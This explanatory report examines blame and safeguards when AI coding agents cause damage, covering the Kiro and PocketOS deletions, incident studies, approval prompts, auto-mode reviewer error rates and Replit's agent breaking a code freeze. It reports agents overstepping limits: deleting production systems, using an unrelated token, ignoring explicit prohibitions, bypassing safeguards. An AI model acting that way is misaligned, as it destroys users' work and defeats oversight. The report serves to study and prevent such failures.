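Training can make agents better at deciding when to ask for clarification. In early 2025, *Ambig-SWE* found that most models could not tell clear programming tasks from unclear ones, and that prompting them to ask helped little. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to decide when a question is worthwhile. The agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, and it decided correctly whether to ask in 84% of cases across vague and clear instructions together. *When and How Should an Agent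 Clarify?* (2026) uses reinforcement learning for the same purpose, letting a model practise its questions on a simulated user. Another approach adds a second agent that looks only for missing information, without retraining the model. In *Ask or Assume?* (2026), this raised the share of unclear programming tasks solved from 61.2% to 69.4%, and the system asked few questions on simple tasks.

These are real gains, but the tests mostly measure whether the agent gets the answer right. They don't show whether a trained agent would also pause before a destructive command.

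### The cost of asking too often

Each question interrupts the user and delays the work, and users may lose confidence in an agent that asks about trivia. Pu and colleagues measured the trade-off by varying what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about how busy its user was. When told that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions over 300 runs, and its average progress on the tasks rose by 25.6 points. When told that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The 142 extra questions, more than half of the larger total, thus added only about a third of the improvement. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of runs on the same tasks, but gained less than half as much per question as Sonnet did under its usual instructions.

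Whether a question is worth asking depends on the stakes:

ask if chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

If a question takes five minutes of the user's time and a wrong guess takes ten minutes to undo, the agent should ask only when it is more than 50% likely to be wrong. If a wrong guess would destroy eight hours of work, the agent should ask whenever the chance of error is above about 1%. By this standard, the agents in UnderSpecBench were wrong to act as readily on a live system as on a contained one. A rule that every agent should ask more would also be wrong, because it would add questions where a bad guess hardly matters.

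### Whose error is a wrong guess?

The argument for blaming the user is that the user gave incomplete instructions and could often have completed them with a few words. With complete instructions, agents in AM-Bench broke a rule in only 1.3% of runs. By this reasoning, an employer who never mentions that a cabinet is private has little reason to complain when a new assistant opens it.

People leave things out of nearly every instruction, so an agent has to fill gaps to be of much use. A sensible test of fault is whether the agent could have noticed, from the information it had, that its guess might be wrong and would be hard to undo. An agent that sees twelve old branches, deletes one and never mentions the other eleven fails that test. The computer at Cali also had a list of beacons that matched the letter R, but it left the choice to the pilot. An agent that opens a profile passes the test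 if the person who wrote its instruction encouraged it to use such material, and the error is then that person's.

An agent that guesses what an unclear instruction means is more at fault if it hides the guess, because the user then has no chance to correct it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) found that three agents that search the web and write reports could respond to a vague question with a well-sourced answer to a different one, usually without indicating that anything was missing. A sentence stating the assumption would have taken the reader a few seconds to read.

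Some of what is called "the agent's error" comes from decisions by the people who built the agent or set it up. Ji and colleagues argue that training which rewards finished tasks encourages agents to act when they should ask. Anyone who then turns off the approval step removes a chance to catch the mistake. Reason calls such decisions latent errors, and users can't easily allow for them. An agent may ask before deleting files in one harness, while the same model in another harness doesn't. Yang and colleagues found that prompts with gaps were twice as likely to produce worse results after a change of model or wording, so an instruction that worked last month may fail after an update.

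In UnderSpecBench, making the target unclear raised the overstep rate by about 31 percentage points. Given identical instructions, the most and least cautious combinations of model and harness differed by 19 points. By this rough comparison, unclear wording had the larger effect, but the choice of model and harness also made a substantial difference. The comparison excludes cases in which agents break clear instructions, which unclear wording can't explain.

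## Deleted systems and the dispute over blame: Amazon's Kiro and PocketOS

An AI agent reportedly deleted part of a working system at Amazon in December 2025, and another deleted a live database at the small software company PocketOS in April 2026. Both cases led to public arguments about whether people or the AI were at fault. Researchers running a controlled test know what the user wanted and what the agent was allowed to do, but both can be disputed after a real accident. Some of the companies describing what happened also sell the agent or the system it damaged.

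### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has a tool called Cost Explorer that shows customers their spending. In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer failed in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the outage lasted 13 hours and that Kiro, an AI coding agent, had caused it. Amazon uses Kiro internally and also sells it.

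The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account. Engineers let Kiro make certain changes, and it decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", the set-up in which the software runs. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them, so Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it. Such changes would normally need a second person's approval, but these did not. A senior employee told the newspaper that this outage and a second one were "small but entirely foreseeable".

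Amazon replied the next day with a post titled *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*. In it, Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role, or set of permissions, that was broader than expected. The two accounts compare as follows:

| | Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
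|---|---|---|
| AI involvement | Engineers let Kiro make the changes | An AI tool was involved, but this was "a coincidence" |
| Deletion | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | Neither confirmed nor denied |
| Permissions | Kiro had the engineer's permissions | The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
| Second reviewer | Not required in this case | Made mandatory for production access afterwards |
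| Scale | 13 hours, in a system that customers use | A "brief" event in one service and one region, with no customer inquiries |
| Second outage involving AI | Yes, with the tool Amazon Q Developer | Not at AWS |

Amazon first called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The two sides therefore agree that an AI tool was involved and that the engineer had too much access. Amazon's new rule also implies that the change didn't require review. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion, the most important claim about what the agent did. No public account gives the engineer's exact instruction, so we can't tell whether it was unclear.

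### Permissions, a reviewer or a different decision

Narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion whatever commands Kiro issued. They would also have stopped a human engineer from making the same mistake, which is the best argument for Amazon's position. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers, with or without AI, generally shouldn't be able to run commands on production systems (the live ones that customers use).

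A second reviewer would probably have prevented the outage too, because a plan to delete a live environment is easy to question, but only if the reviewer had seen the plan and read it carefully. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, a company that sells code-checking software. Of those developers, 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project.

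By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, so there may also have been a check before any review. Amazon has not said whether that setting was on. If it was, the engineer approved the deletion, and if it wasn't, somebody had chosen to let the agent act without asking. Either way, a person's decision contributed, as Amazon maintains.

The outage would not have happened, even with the same permissions, if Kiro had repaired the environment in place or asked before deleting it. Amazon argued that the same issue could occur "with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". That is true of the permissions, but they explain only why nothing stopped the deletion, not why Kiro chose it. An ordinary tool deletes an environment when someone tells it to or when it has a bug, whereas Kiro reportedly selected deletion as the solution to a problem. An engineer might have made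 the same choice, since rebuilding from scratch is a common way to fix a broken test system, but people would then readily call that choice a cause of the outage.

Any of these changes would probably have been enough, so what counts as the cause depends on how far back an investigator looks. In NHTSA's survey of American car crashes, the critical reason was usually the last failure before the impact, which here would be Kiro's decision. Amazon went back one step further, to the engineer. It could have gone further still, since the engineer may not have set up the unexpectedly broad access. If someone else configured the role too broadly, that was a latent error, and calling it "user error" is misleading.

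Management may also have contributed. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon's leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use of Kiro and closely tracked adoption. That would have given engineers a reason to hand tasks to the agent, though nobody has shown that it affected the decision to use Kiro for this task.

Both accounts warrant some caution because the newspaper's sources were anonymous and Amazon has a product to protect. Amazon's internal analysis of the event could settle much of the dispute, but the company hasn't made it public.

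Amazon gave a similar explanation after its retail website and app had several outages within a week in March 2026. It said that only one involved an AI tool, and that in this case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon described the cause as "unrelated to AI" and again referred to user error. But acting on a machine's wrong advice is a standard example of automation bias, which requires both a person and a machine. The outdated wiki was a latent error by whoever should have maintained it. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that, according to CNBC, someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it.

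### PocketOS: nine seconds and a forgotten token

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. In April 2026 its founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote on X that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database in about nine seconds. The agent came from Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The ABC News article *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports Crane's account and a reply from Railway, which hosted the data.

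The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that some login details didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. This required an access token, which works like a password for software, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. According to a passage from Crane's post in The Daily WTF, PocketOS didn't know that the token also allowed deletions, and Railway gave no warning when the company created it.

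Railway's system carried out the command without requiring confirmation. The volume contained the live database, and its backups seemed to disappear with it. PocketOS appeared to have lost three months of reservations, and the disruption lasted about 30 hours. Railway then recovered everything from separate disaster backups, within half an hour of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacting Crane.

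When Crane confronted the agent, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. The model generated this explanation afterward, so it isn't a record of how the model reached its decision. But agents in UnderSpecBench often made the same mistake when the target was unclear.

Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully authorised token, but acknowledged that it had used an old route into Railway's system that lacked the usual delay on deletions. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same command through the API, the interface for software, deleted the volume at once. A week later, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that the 48-hour period now applied to both.

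That gap was another latent error, and Railway had already had a chance to notice it. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's forum, a customer asked to recover a volume deleted on 13 April, less than two weeks before Crane's post. An employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated, and that the 48-hour period covered only deletions made through the website.

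Railway fixed its API. Crane said PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do, but The Daily WTF questioned why the company kept it among its code at all. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib's article contains no reply from either.

A token limited to web domains would have prevented the deletion, as would an agent that stopped when the login details didn't match. The 48-hour delay would have let PocketOS reverse the deletion almost immediately. A more careful instruction was the remedy least likely to help, because nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and a user who assigns a routine task on a test system has little reason to list the live volumes that the agent mustn't touch.

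In Reason's account of complex systems, designers or managers usually make the earlier mistakes and a person at the controls makes the last one. In these two accidents, people made the earlier mistakes by leaving broad permissions available to the agents, and an agent, rather than a person, made the last one. Anyone who thinks it unfair to blame a pilot for a designer's mistake should be equally careful about blaming only the agent.

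### Causes in 290 public reports

Two well-publicised accidents can't show how often each party contributes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger sample to study how coding agents damage, delete or leak files. It draws on 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, covering 13 harnesses. Most (205) were issues that users filed on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a national database of software vulnerabilities.

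The researchers read 100 reports to define their categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and they reviewed its labels by hand. A report could have several causes:

| Role | Reports | Share | Causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | 58% | Took an action that didn't match the user's intent (130), didn't follow instructions (56), or followed an attacker's hidden instructions (21) |
| Harness | 218 | 75% | Had safeguards that failed or that agents could bypass (147), or fixed permissions that didn't suit the task (130) |
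| User's review | 105 | 36% | Let the agent act without approval (80), or got approval requests that didn't show a command's effects (31) |

The average report involved more than one role:

(168 + 218 + 105) ÷ 290 = 1.7 roles per report

In one case, the tool's design, the user's decision and the model's behavior all contributed to the loss of files. A Cursor user wanted the agent to clear up duplicate files, but the tool's deletion protection couldn't distinguish duplicates from other files, so the user switched it off. The agent later went beyond the duplicates and deleted 90% of the project.

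On these figures, the user contributed less often than either the model or the harness. But the table omits some user errors, because Zhong and colleagues looked only at how users reviewed the agent's actions and had no category for unclear instructions. If a user wrote something vague and the agent misread it, the researchers recorded a wrong action by the model.

Their other numbers allow a rough range. In 76 reports the model pursued the wrong goal, and in 50 it did more than the user had asked. If unclear wording lay behind every one of these, and none of them already had a user cause, the user's share would reach its highest possible value:

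(105 + 76 + 50) ÷ 290 = 80%

It could also be lower than 36%. An approval request that hides what a command does is arguably a fault in the harness. If only the reports in which users let the agent act without approval count against them, the share is

80 ÷ 290 = 28%

The true figure is probably well below 80%, because some of the instructions were clear. One user asked an agent to archive files, and it deleted them. Another told an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. Still, the range is too wide for 36% to be a reliable estimate of the share of agent accidents caused by human error.

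The sampling makes the user's share even harder to estimate. Zhong and colleagues left out reports in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. That makes sense in a study of how agents misuse files, but it removes the plainest human errors, such as ordering the deletion of the wrong folder. People also file GitHub issues to get a product fixed, so they have more reason to describe its faults than their own. Only 158 of the 290 reports describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate how an attack could work, and 83 describe a weakness not shown to have hurt anyone. Reports of these last two kinds are, almost by definition, mostly about product flaws.

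The harness figure is the hardest to interpret. People write harnesses, so a safeguard that an agent can bypass is a design error. At least three-quarters of the reports have a human cause if designers are counted among the people responsible, but about a third do if only users are counted. The same choice changed the American nuclear industry's figure from 92% to 8%. Zhong and colleagues propose a new file system that keeps an agent's changes reversible, which would help regardless of who made the mistake.

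### 695 incidents and what users could still do

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) examines what users could see, stop or undo when an agent failed. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, searched 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents. They found 950 candidates after removing duplicates, checked each one against its sources, and kept 695. About 8% of a sample of the records they had passed over also qualified, so the search probably missed more than 200.

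Their definition of an agent is broad and includes chatbots and voice assistants. In 453 incidents a person took part at each step, and in the other 242 the agent led the task. The researchers sorted the failures into 12 types, which can overlap. These five bear most directly on blame:

| Type of failure | Person took part at each step (453) | Agent led the task (242) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did more than the user understood they had delegated | 170 | 91 |
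| The user had no easy way to pause or limit the agent | 45 | 36 |
| The failure was visible, but there was no time to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| Permission for one purpose extended to others | 16 | 28 |
| Nobody could undo or properly remedy the harm | 22 | 20 |

When the agent led the task, 22% of the incidents left no time to intervene, compared with about 1% of the other incidents. A supervisor can't be blamed for failing to intervene when there was no time to do so, and the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds, is one of the examples. Wang and colleagues warn that their numbers depend on which incidents people reported, so they don't show how common each failure is. Still, it makes sense that a person has less time to react when an agent takes many steps alone.

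None of the 12 types identifies who was at fault. The study argues that the same model can fail differently on the same task depending on how much it does between a person's checks, and that part of the responsibility belongs to whoever configured the system. Like Amazon's explanation, it treats access as central. But Amazon blamed a user, while the study's argument would put some of the blame on the organisation that decided what the agent could access without a second approval, which in the Kiro case was Amazon.

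The study also shows how research can present a disputed story as fact. It says Kiro was assigned to fix a bug, which Amazon has not confirmed, and that the outage was at least the second such disruption in a few months, which Amazon rejects as far as AWS is concerned. *Incident 1442* in the AI Incident Database, one of the two databases the study used, gives a more careful account, noting that Amazon disputed the reported cause. Researchers who code hundreds of press reports can't investigate each one, so their categories are more trustworthy than the details they give of any single case.

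### Complaints from people who delegate work

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, October 2026) drew on a much larger set of complaints, taken from 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about AI. A language model found 6,623 passages, in 4,367 posts, in which a user described an agent handling a delegated task badly, and sorted them into 23 categories. On a human-labeled sample, about 95% of the failures it reported were correct, but it missed about a third of the failures.

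The largest category, at 15.4% of the passages, was an agent that kept running without making progress, which wastes time and money but seldom destroys anything. Four others are more relevant to blame: the agent ignored an explicit instruction (13.0%), departed from the expected course, such as an agreed plan (11.5%), did work outside the task (7.5%), or took a consequential action without asking (4.2%). Complaints that an agent had acted without asking were more than three times as common as complaints that it had asked unnecessarily (276 to 81).

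The first of these is the best evidence here that unclear wording can't explain everything, because the users had stated what they wanted. But it depends on their own accounts, and people may remember their instructions as clearer than they were. The study defines a failure as a departure from what the user expected, so it can't identify unreasonable expectations, and it has no category for user mistakes. Failures to follow instructions and plans also fell from 31% to 21% of complaints over the 18 months. Models may have got better at following instructions, or people may have begun to give them longer tasks with other problems.

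The researchers then showed descriptions of these failures to 73 experienced users, each of whom rated five categories. How often a failure appeared on Reddit barely correlated with how many of these users had experienced it (0.03). The Reddit percentages therefore can't be used as accident rates, or even to rank failures by frequency. The users also rated the most serious failures as the hardest to notice, which weakens the case for relying on an attentive supervisor to catch them.

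When asked what they would do differently in the long run, the users most often proposed changing their instructions (36% of the proposed measures). When agents had exceeded their authority, users tended to propose changing permissions instead. Amazon and Railway also changed what a single person or program could do without a check or a way to undo it after their accidents.

### What the counts imply about people

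These collections don't support the claim that users are the main cause of harm by AI agents. In the 290 reports, the model contributed to the harm more often than the user's review did, and the Reddit complaints include hundreds in which the user had given an explicit instruction. The claim is easier to defend if it is about people in general, including the developers and employers who decide what an agent can access. But that broader claim doesn't support the usual conclusion that users should be more careful.

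It also matters that the best remedy for an accident need not address its main cause. The formula for supervised machines also works for agents, with permissions and delays in place of the supervisor:

losses = destructive errors by the agent × share that nothing blocks or reverses

In an invented example, an agent tries to delete the wrong thing 10 times in 100,000 tasks, and half of those attempts are neither blocked nor reversed, causing five losses. Halving the agent's errors would prevent two or three of those losses, while permissions and delays that let through only one attempt in 50 would prevent nearly all of them. Tightening the controls is often easier too, since an administrator can narrow a token's permissions in minutes and nobody can guarantee a model's judgement. This is a good reason for Amazon to have fixed its access controls, but it doesn't show that the agent's decision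 was harmless, because there would be nothing to block if agents made no destructive errors.

None of the sources establish whether an agent is more dangerous than an engineer with the same access. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, according to The Decoder, and that may be true. Its systems can also fail badly without an AI agent. In October 2025, a bug in AWS's automation software caused a 15-hour outage that disrupted services including Alexa, Snapchat and Fortnite, which was far more serious than the loss of Cost Explorer in one region. But error rates can't be calculated from failures alone, without a count of the tasks that went well. To test Amazon's statement, someone would have to compare the rates of damaging changes made by engineers and by agents on similar work with similar permissions. Amazon is one of the few companies likely to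 have the necessary records, and it has published no such comparison.

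## Approval prompts and other ways of supervising AI agents

Like Kiro, most harnesses for coding agents ask the user for approval by default. The model proposes an action, such as running a command that deletes a file. The harness checks the action against a list of rules. If no rule allows or forbids it, the harness pauses and shows it to the user, who can allow it, refuse it, or allow all similar actions from then on. The harness carries out an approved action and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next step.

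### Why prompts wear out

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval by default before every file change and command. Anthropic concedes in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that users therefore couldn't start a large task and walk away. A long session can bring hundreds of requests. Reading 200 of them properly, at 15 seconds each, would take 50 minutes, and the agent sits idle whenever the user is away. One of the 18 software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

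Users also learn little from the prompt, because it shows the command but not what the command will change. A short command that runs an installation script looks routine, but a user who approves it approves everything in the script. Long commands are no easier to assess, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote commands of up to 330 characters when Zhong and colleagues gave it simple file jobs.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that did exactly what the user had requested but also did hidden damage. One deployed a project but overwrote a source file, and the other updated a database but deleted three of its tables. The proposed remedy is to run a command in an isolated environment first and give the approver a short report of its effects. In both cases the report contained enough evidence to block the command, and the agent then found a safe way to do the job. The approver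 in these tests was a model, which took about three seconds per decision with or without the report.

### What a 93% approval rate shows

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97% (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic cites these rates as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

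A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that a user was careless, because most requests may deserve approval. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful, and two users each approve 93% of the requests. The careful user refuses all 10 harmful requests, along with 60 harmless ones that take an approach the user dislikes. The careless user refuses 70 at random and, on average, catches fewer than one of the harmful ones.

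Some evidence suggests that people pay closer attention to the requests that matter. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 practitioners answered questions about permissions. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. But 77% said they look more closely when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges. A third said they had become less careful over time.

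Users also supervise agents outside approval prompts. *SWE-chat* (2026), which analyses real coding sessions, found that people using Claude Code objected to its work after about 46% of their instructions. Experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. A plan is easier to judge than a command, though rejecting a plan may only mean that the user wants something changed.

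In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who hadn't (43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much each developer used agents. Developers who inspected diffs, which show the changed lines of a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. That may be because a diff gives them something concrete to check.

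To test people's attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Each saw only one planted command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who had got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic also had an alternative to promote. Still, developers who caught such commands four times as often as these testers would miss almost half of them, which is too many for a good safeguard, whoever does the checking.

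### Automatic approval

Anthropic introduced auto mode to address approval fatigue. In this mode, a second model decides whether to allow an action. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. For most other actions, the reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which could mislead it. A quick first pass leans towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. After a block, the agent looks for a safer approach. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the harness prompts the user.

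Anthropic published these error rates:

| Test | Actions | Error | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real work by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of an agent exceeding its task | 52 | Action missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Attempt missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass prevents many unnecessary blocks but lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A request to clean something up, for example, doesn't authorise every destructive way of doing so. The reviewing model thus has the same problem with underspecified instructions as the agent it checks.

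Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched approval prompts off, and arguably a step back for anyone who reads every request carefully. By summer 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with prompts switched off.

In the August experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The results also show how little the testers would have added as a second check. Of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, they refused six:

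6 ÷ (1,053 − 937) = 5%

Using both checks would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. In a separate test, the AI safety company Apollo Research devised attacks to find auto mode's weak points. The reviewer missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

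Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic still recommends that a person review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

Users don't always know which kind of review they are getting. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that Claude, when set to "Needs approval", sometimes let a model approve an action without telling the user. In the paper's example, the action was creating an email draft, which is harmless in itself. But a user who believes that every action waits for their consent may watch the agent less closely.

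### A scripted day with 18 actions

The developers in these studies can at least read a command. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 Americans from outside the software industry. In August 2026, they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Each request described the action in plain language.

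The first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed actions that seemed to fit the task and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first set rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approve everything individually | Model reviews first | Own rules |
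|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching requests approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent on rules and decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group that set its own rules blocked the fewest overreaching actions, about 20 percentage points fewer than the group that approved every action individually. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, the difference between the rules group and the model-reviewed group could have been due to chance. Rules reduced the number of requests but didn't reliably save time, and participants in all three groups felt about equally in control.

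The main reason is that people rarely used their rules to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left the decision for later, when they usually said yes. People individually approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two of the seven overreaching actions without interfering with the tasks, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it.

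It is less clear why this group approved so many requests. People who had written "never" for deletions weren't asked about them, so those who were asked may have been more permissive. But that can't be the whole explanation, because even counting the actions that the rules handled automatically, 60% of overreaching actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action individually. Perhaps people feel protected by rules they have written, but the study didn't collect participants' reasons.

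The session took about 11 minutes, so fatigue is unlikely to explain the results. Many participants probably found the extra actions useful, since at least 84% in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Approving something outside the task isn't necessarily an error. But participants also approved 24 of 56 requests to do the kinds of things they had said beforehand an assistant should never do.

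The model in the second group referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved nearly half of them. A reviewer that detects every problem is therefore much less useful if a person can approve the action anyway. Claude Code's auto mode partly avoids this problem by blocking the action and having the agent try something else.

The day was simulated, so nobody could lose money or data. The four broad rules may also have been too crude for people to commit to. Yan recruited extra people only for the rules group, though the result was similar without them. Yan's suggestions include letting reversible actions proceed and giving the user time to cancel or undo them.

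### YoloFS: changes that wait for review

Zhong and colleagues built a file system along these lines called YoloFS, after "YOLO mode", a nickname for running an agent without approval prompts. A file system is the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files. YoloFS does three things for someone working with an agent.

YoloFS holds the agent's changes in a separate area. The agent sees its edited files as if they were real, but the user's own files don't change until the user reviews and accepts the edits. YoloFS also saves a snapshot after each command and gives the agent a list of the files that changed. If the agent notices damage, it can return to an earlier snapshot and try again. YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens something sensitive, such as a file of login keys. It names the file, so the user doesn't have to work out what a command might do, and the user can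 turn the answer into a lasting rule. The agent can't accept its own changes or grant itself access.

The researchers tested Claude Code on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage. In one, for example, a code formatter also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, the agent did the damage in 10 tasks and asked the user first in one. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the damage for part of the task, such as when a deployment script copied the source code elsewhere and then deleted the original folder. Those changes were still pending the user's review.

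On 112 routine file operations, Claude Code succeeded 98% of the time without YoloFS and 99% with it, and interruptions fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Codex completed every task without YoloFS, also with 0.4 interruptions per task. Codex runs commands in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, and prompts the user only when a command has to run outside it.

The final review is the weak point. The study didn't test whether a user would have rejected the damage in the three remaining tasks. Its projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, whereas a real session may change dozens of files. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 55% found large changes difficult to review. A user who has stopped reading prompts may also accept a long list of changes without reading it.

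YoloFS doesn't cover databases or cloud services either, so it couldn't have undone the deletion at PocketOS. It could have helped only if someone had configured it to guard the file that contained the token.

### Approval, undo and narrow permissions compared

Narrow permissions, such as a token that can't delete anything, require a different kind of attention from the user than approval or undo:

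| Method | What the person has to do | Harm that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | Judge each command before seeing its effects, sometimes hundreds of times | Anything approved by mistake |
| Review afterwards, with undo | Judge the results, ideally once per task | Leaked secrets, sent messages, payments and changes the system didn't record |
| Narrow permissions | Work out in advance what the task needs, and adjust when the agent gets stuck | Damage inside the permitted area |

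Undo is the only one of these methods that can reverse damage. It suits most of the damage to files that Zhong and colleagues collected, since 44% of the 207 reports of actual harm or demonstrated attacks involved overwriting and 39% involved deletion. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the victims had permanently lost some or all of the data. The remaining 17% of the reports concerned leaked secrets, which undo cannot make private again. Changing a leaked password limits the damage, but only if the user finds out about the leak.

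Limits on that kind of harm have to be in place before the agent acts. Narrow permissions work without anyone's attention once set, and they also reduce the number of prompts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that running Claude Code in a sandbox cut prompts by 84% in the company's own use.

The limits are hard to choose. Tight limits can block legitimate work, and annoyed users may switch them off, while loose ones leave the agent able to damage anything they let it change. Some harnesses instead filter commands by their wording, which is unreliable because the wording doesn't determine what a command will do.

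Many users already know some of the limits they want. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data and 56% would never give it full administrator rights. Only 23% ruled out deletion, which is reasonable if users keep backups. A harness that enforced such limits would spare people from refusing the same request repeatedly.

If people could undo an agent's actions and narrow its permissions, they would need to approve only actions that are hard to reverse and that no rule can settle in advance, such as sending a particular email or paying a particular bill. People might read requests more carefully if they received only a few a day, but Yan's participants received between 10 and 18 plain-language requests on average and still approved 40% to 67% of the overreaching ones they saw.

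## AI agents that broke clear limits: Replit, an emptied inbox and OpenAI's reports

Unclear wording can explain why an agent guesses wrong, but not why it does something its user has plainly forbidden. In two well-known cases, agents broke explicit limits, one involving a company's database and the other a researcher's email.

### A code freeze and an inbox

Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs software. In July 2025, while a company's founder was using the agent, it deleted the company's production database. A freeze was in force, so the agent was not supposed to change anything. Wang and colleagues quote the agent's report that it had acted "without permission during an active code and action freeze". The founder learned of the deletion only after it was complete.

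Different wording probably would not have helped, since a freeze already covers every database and every kind of change. Removing the agent's write access to the live database during the freeze would have worked.

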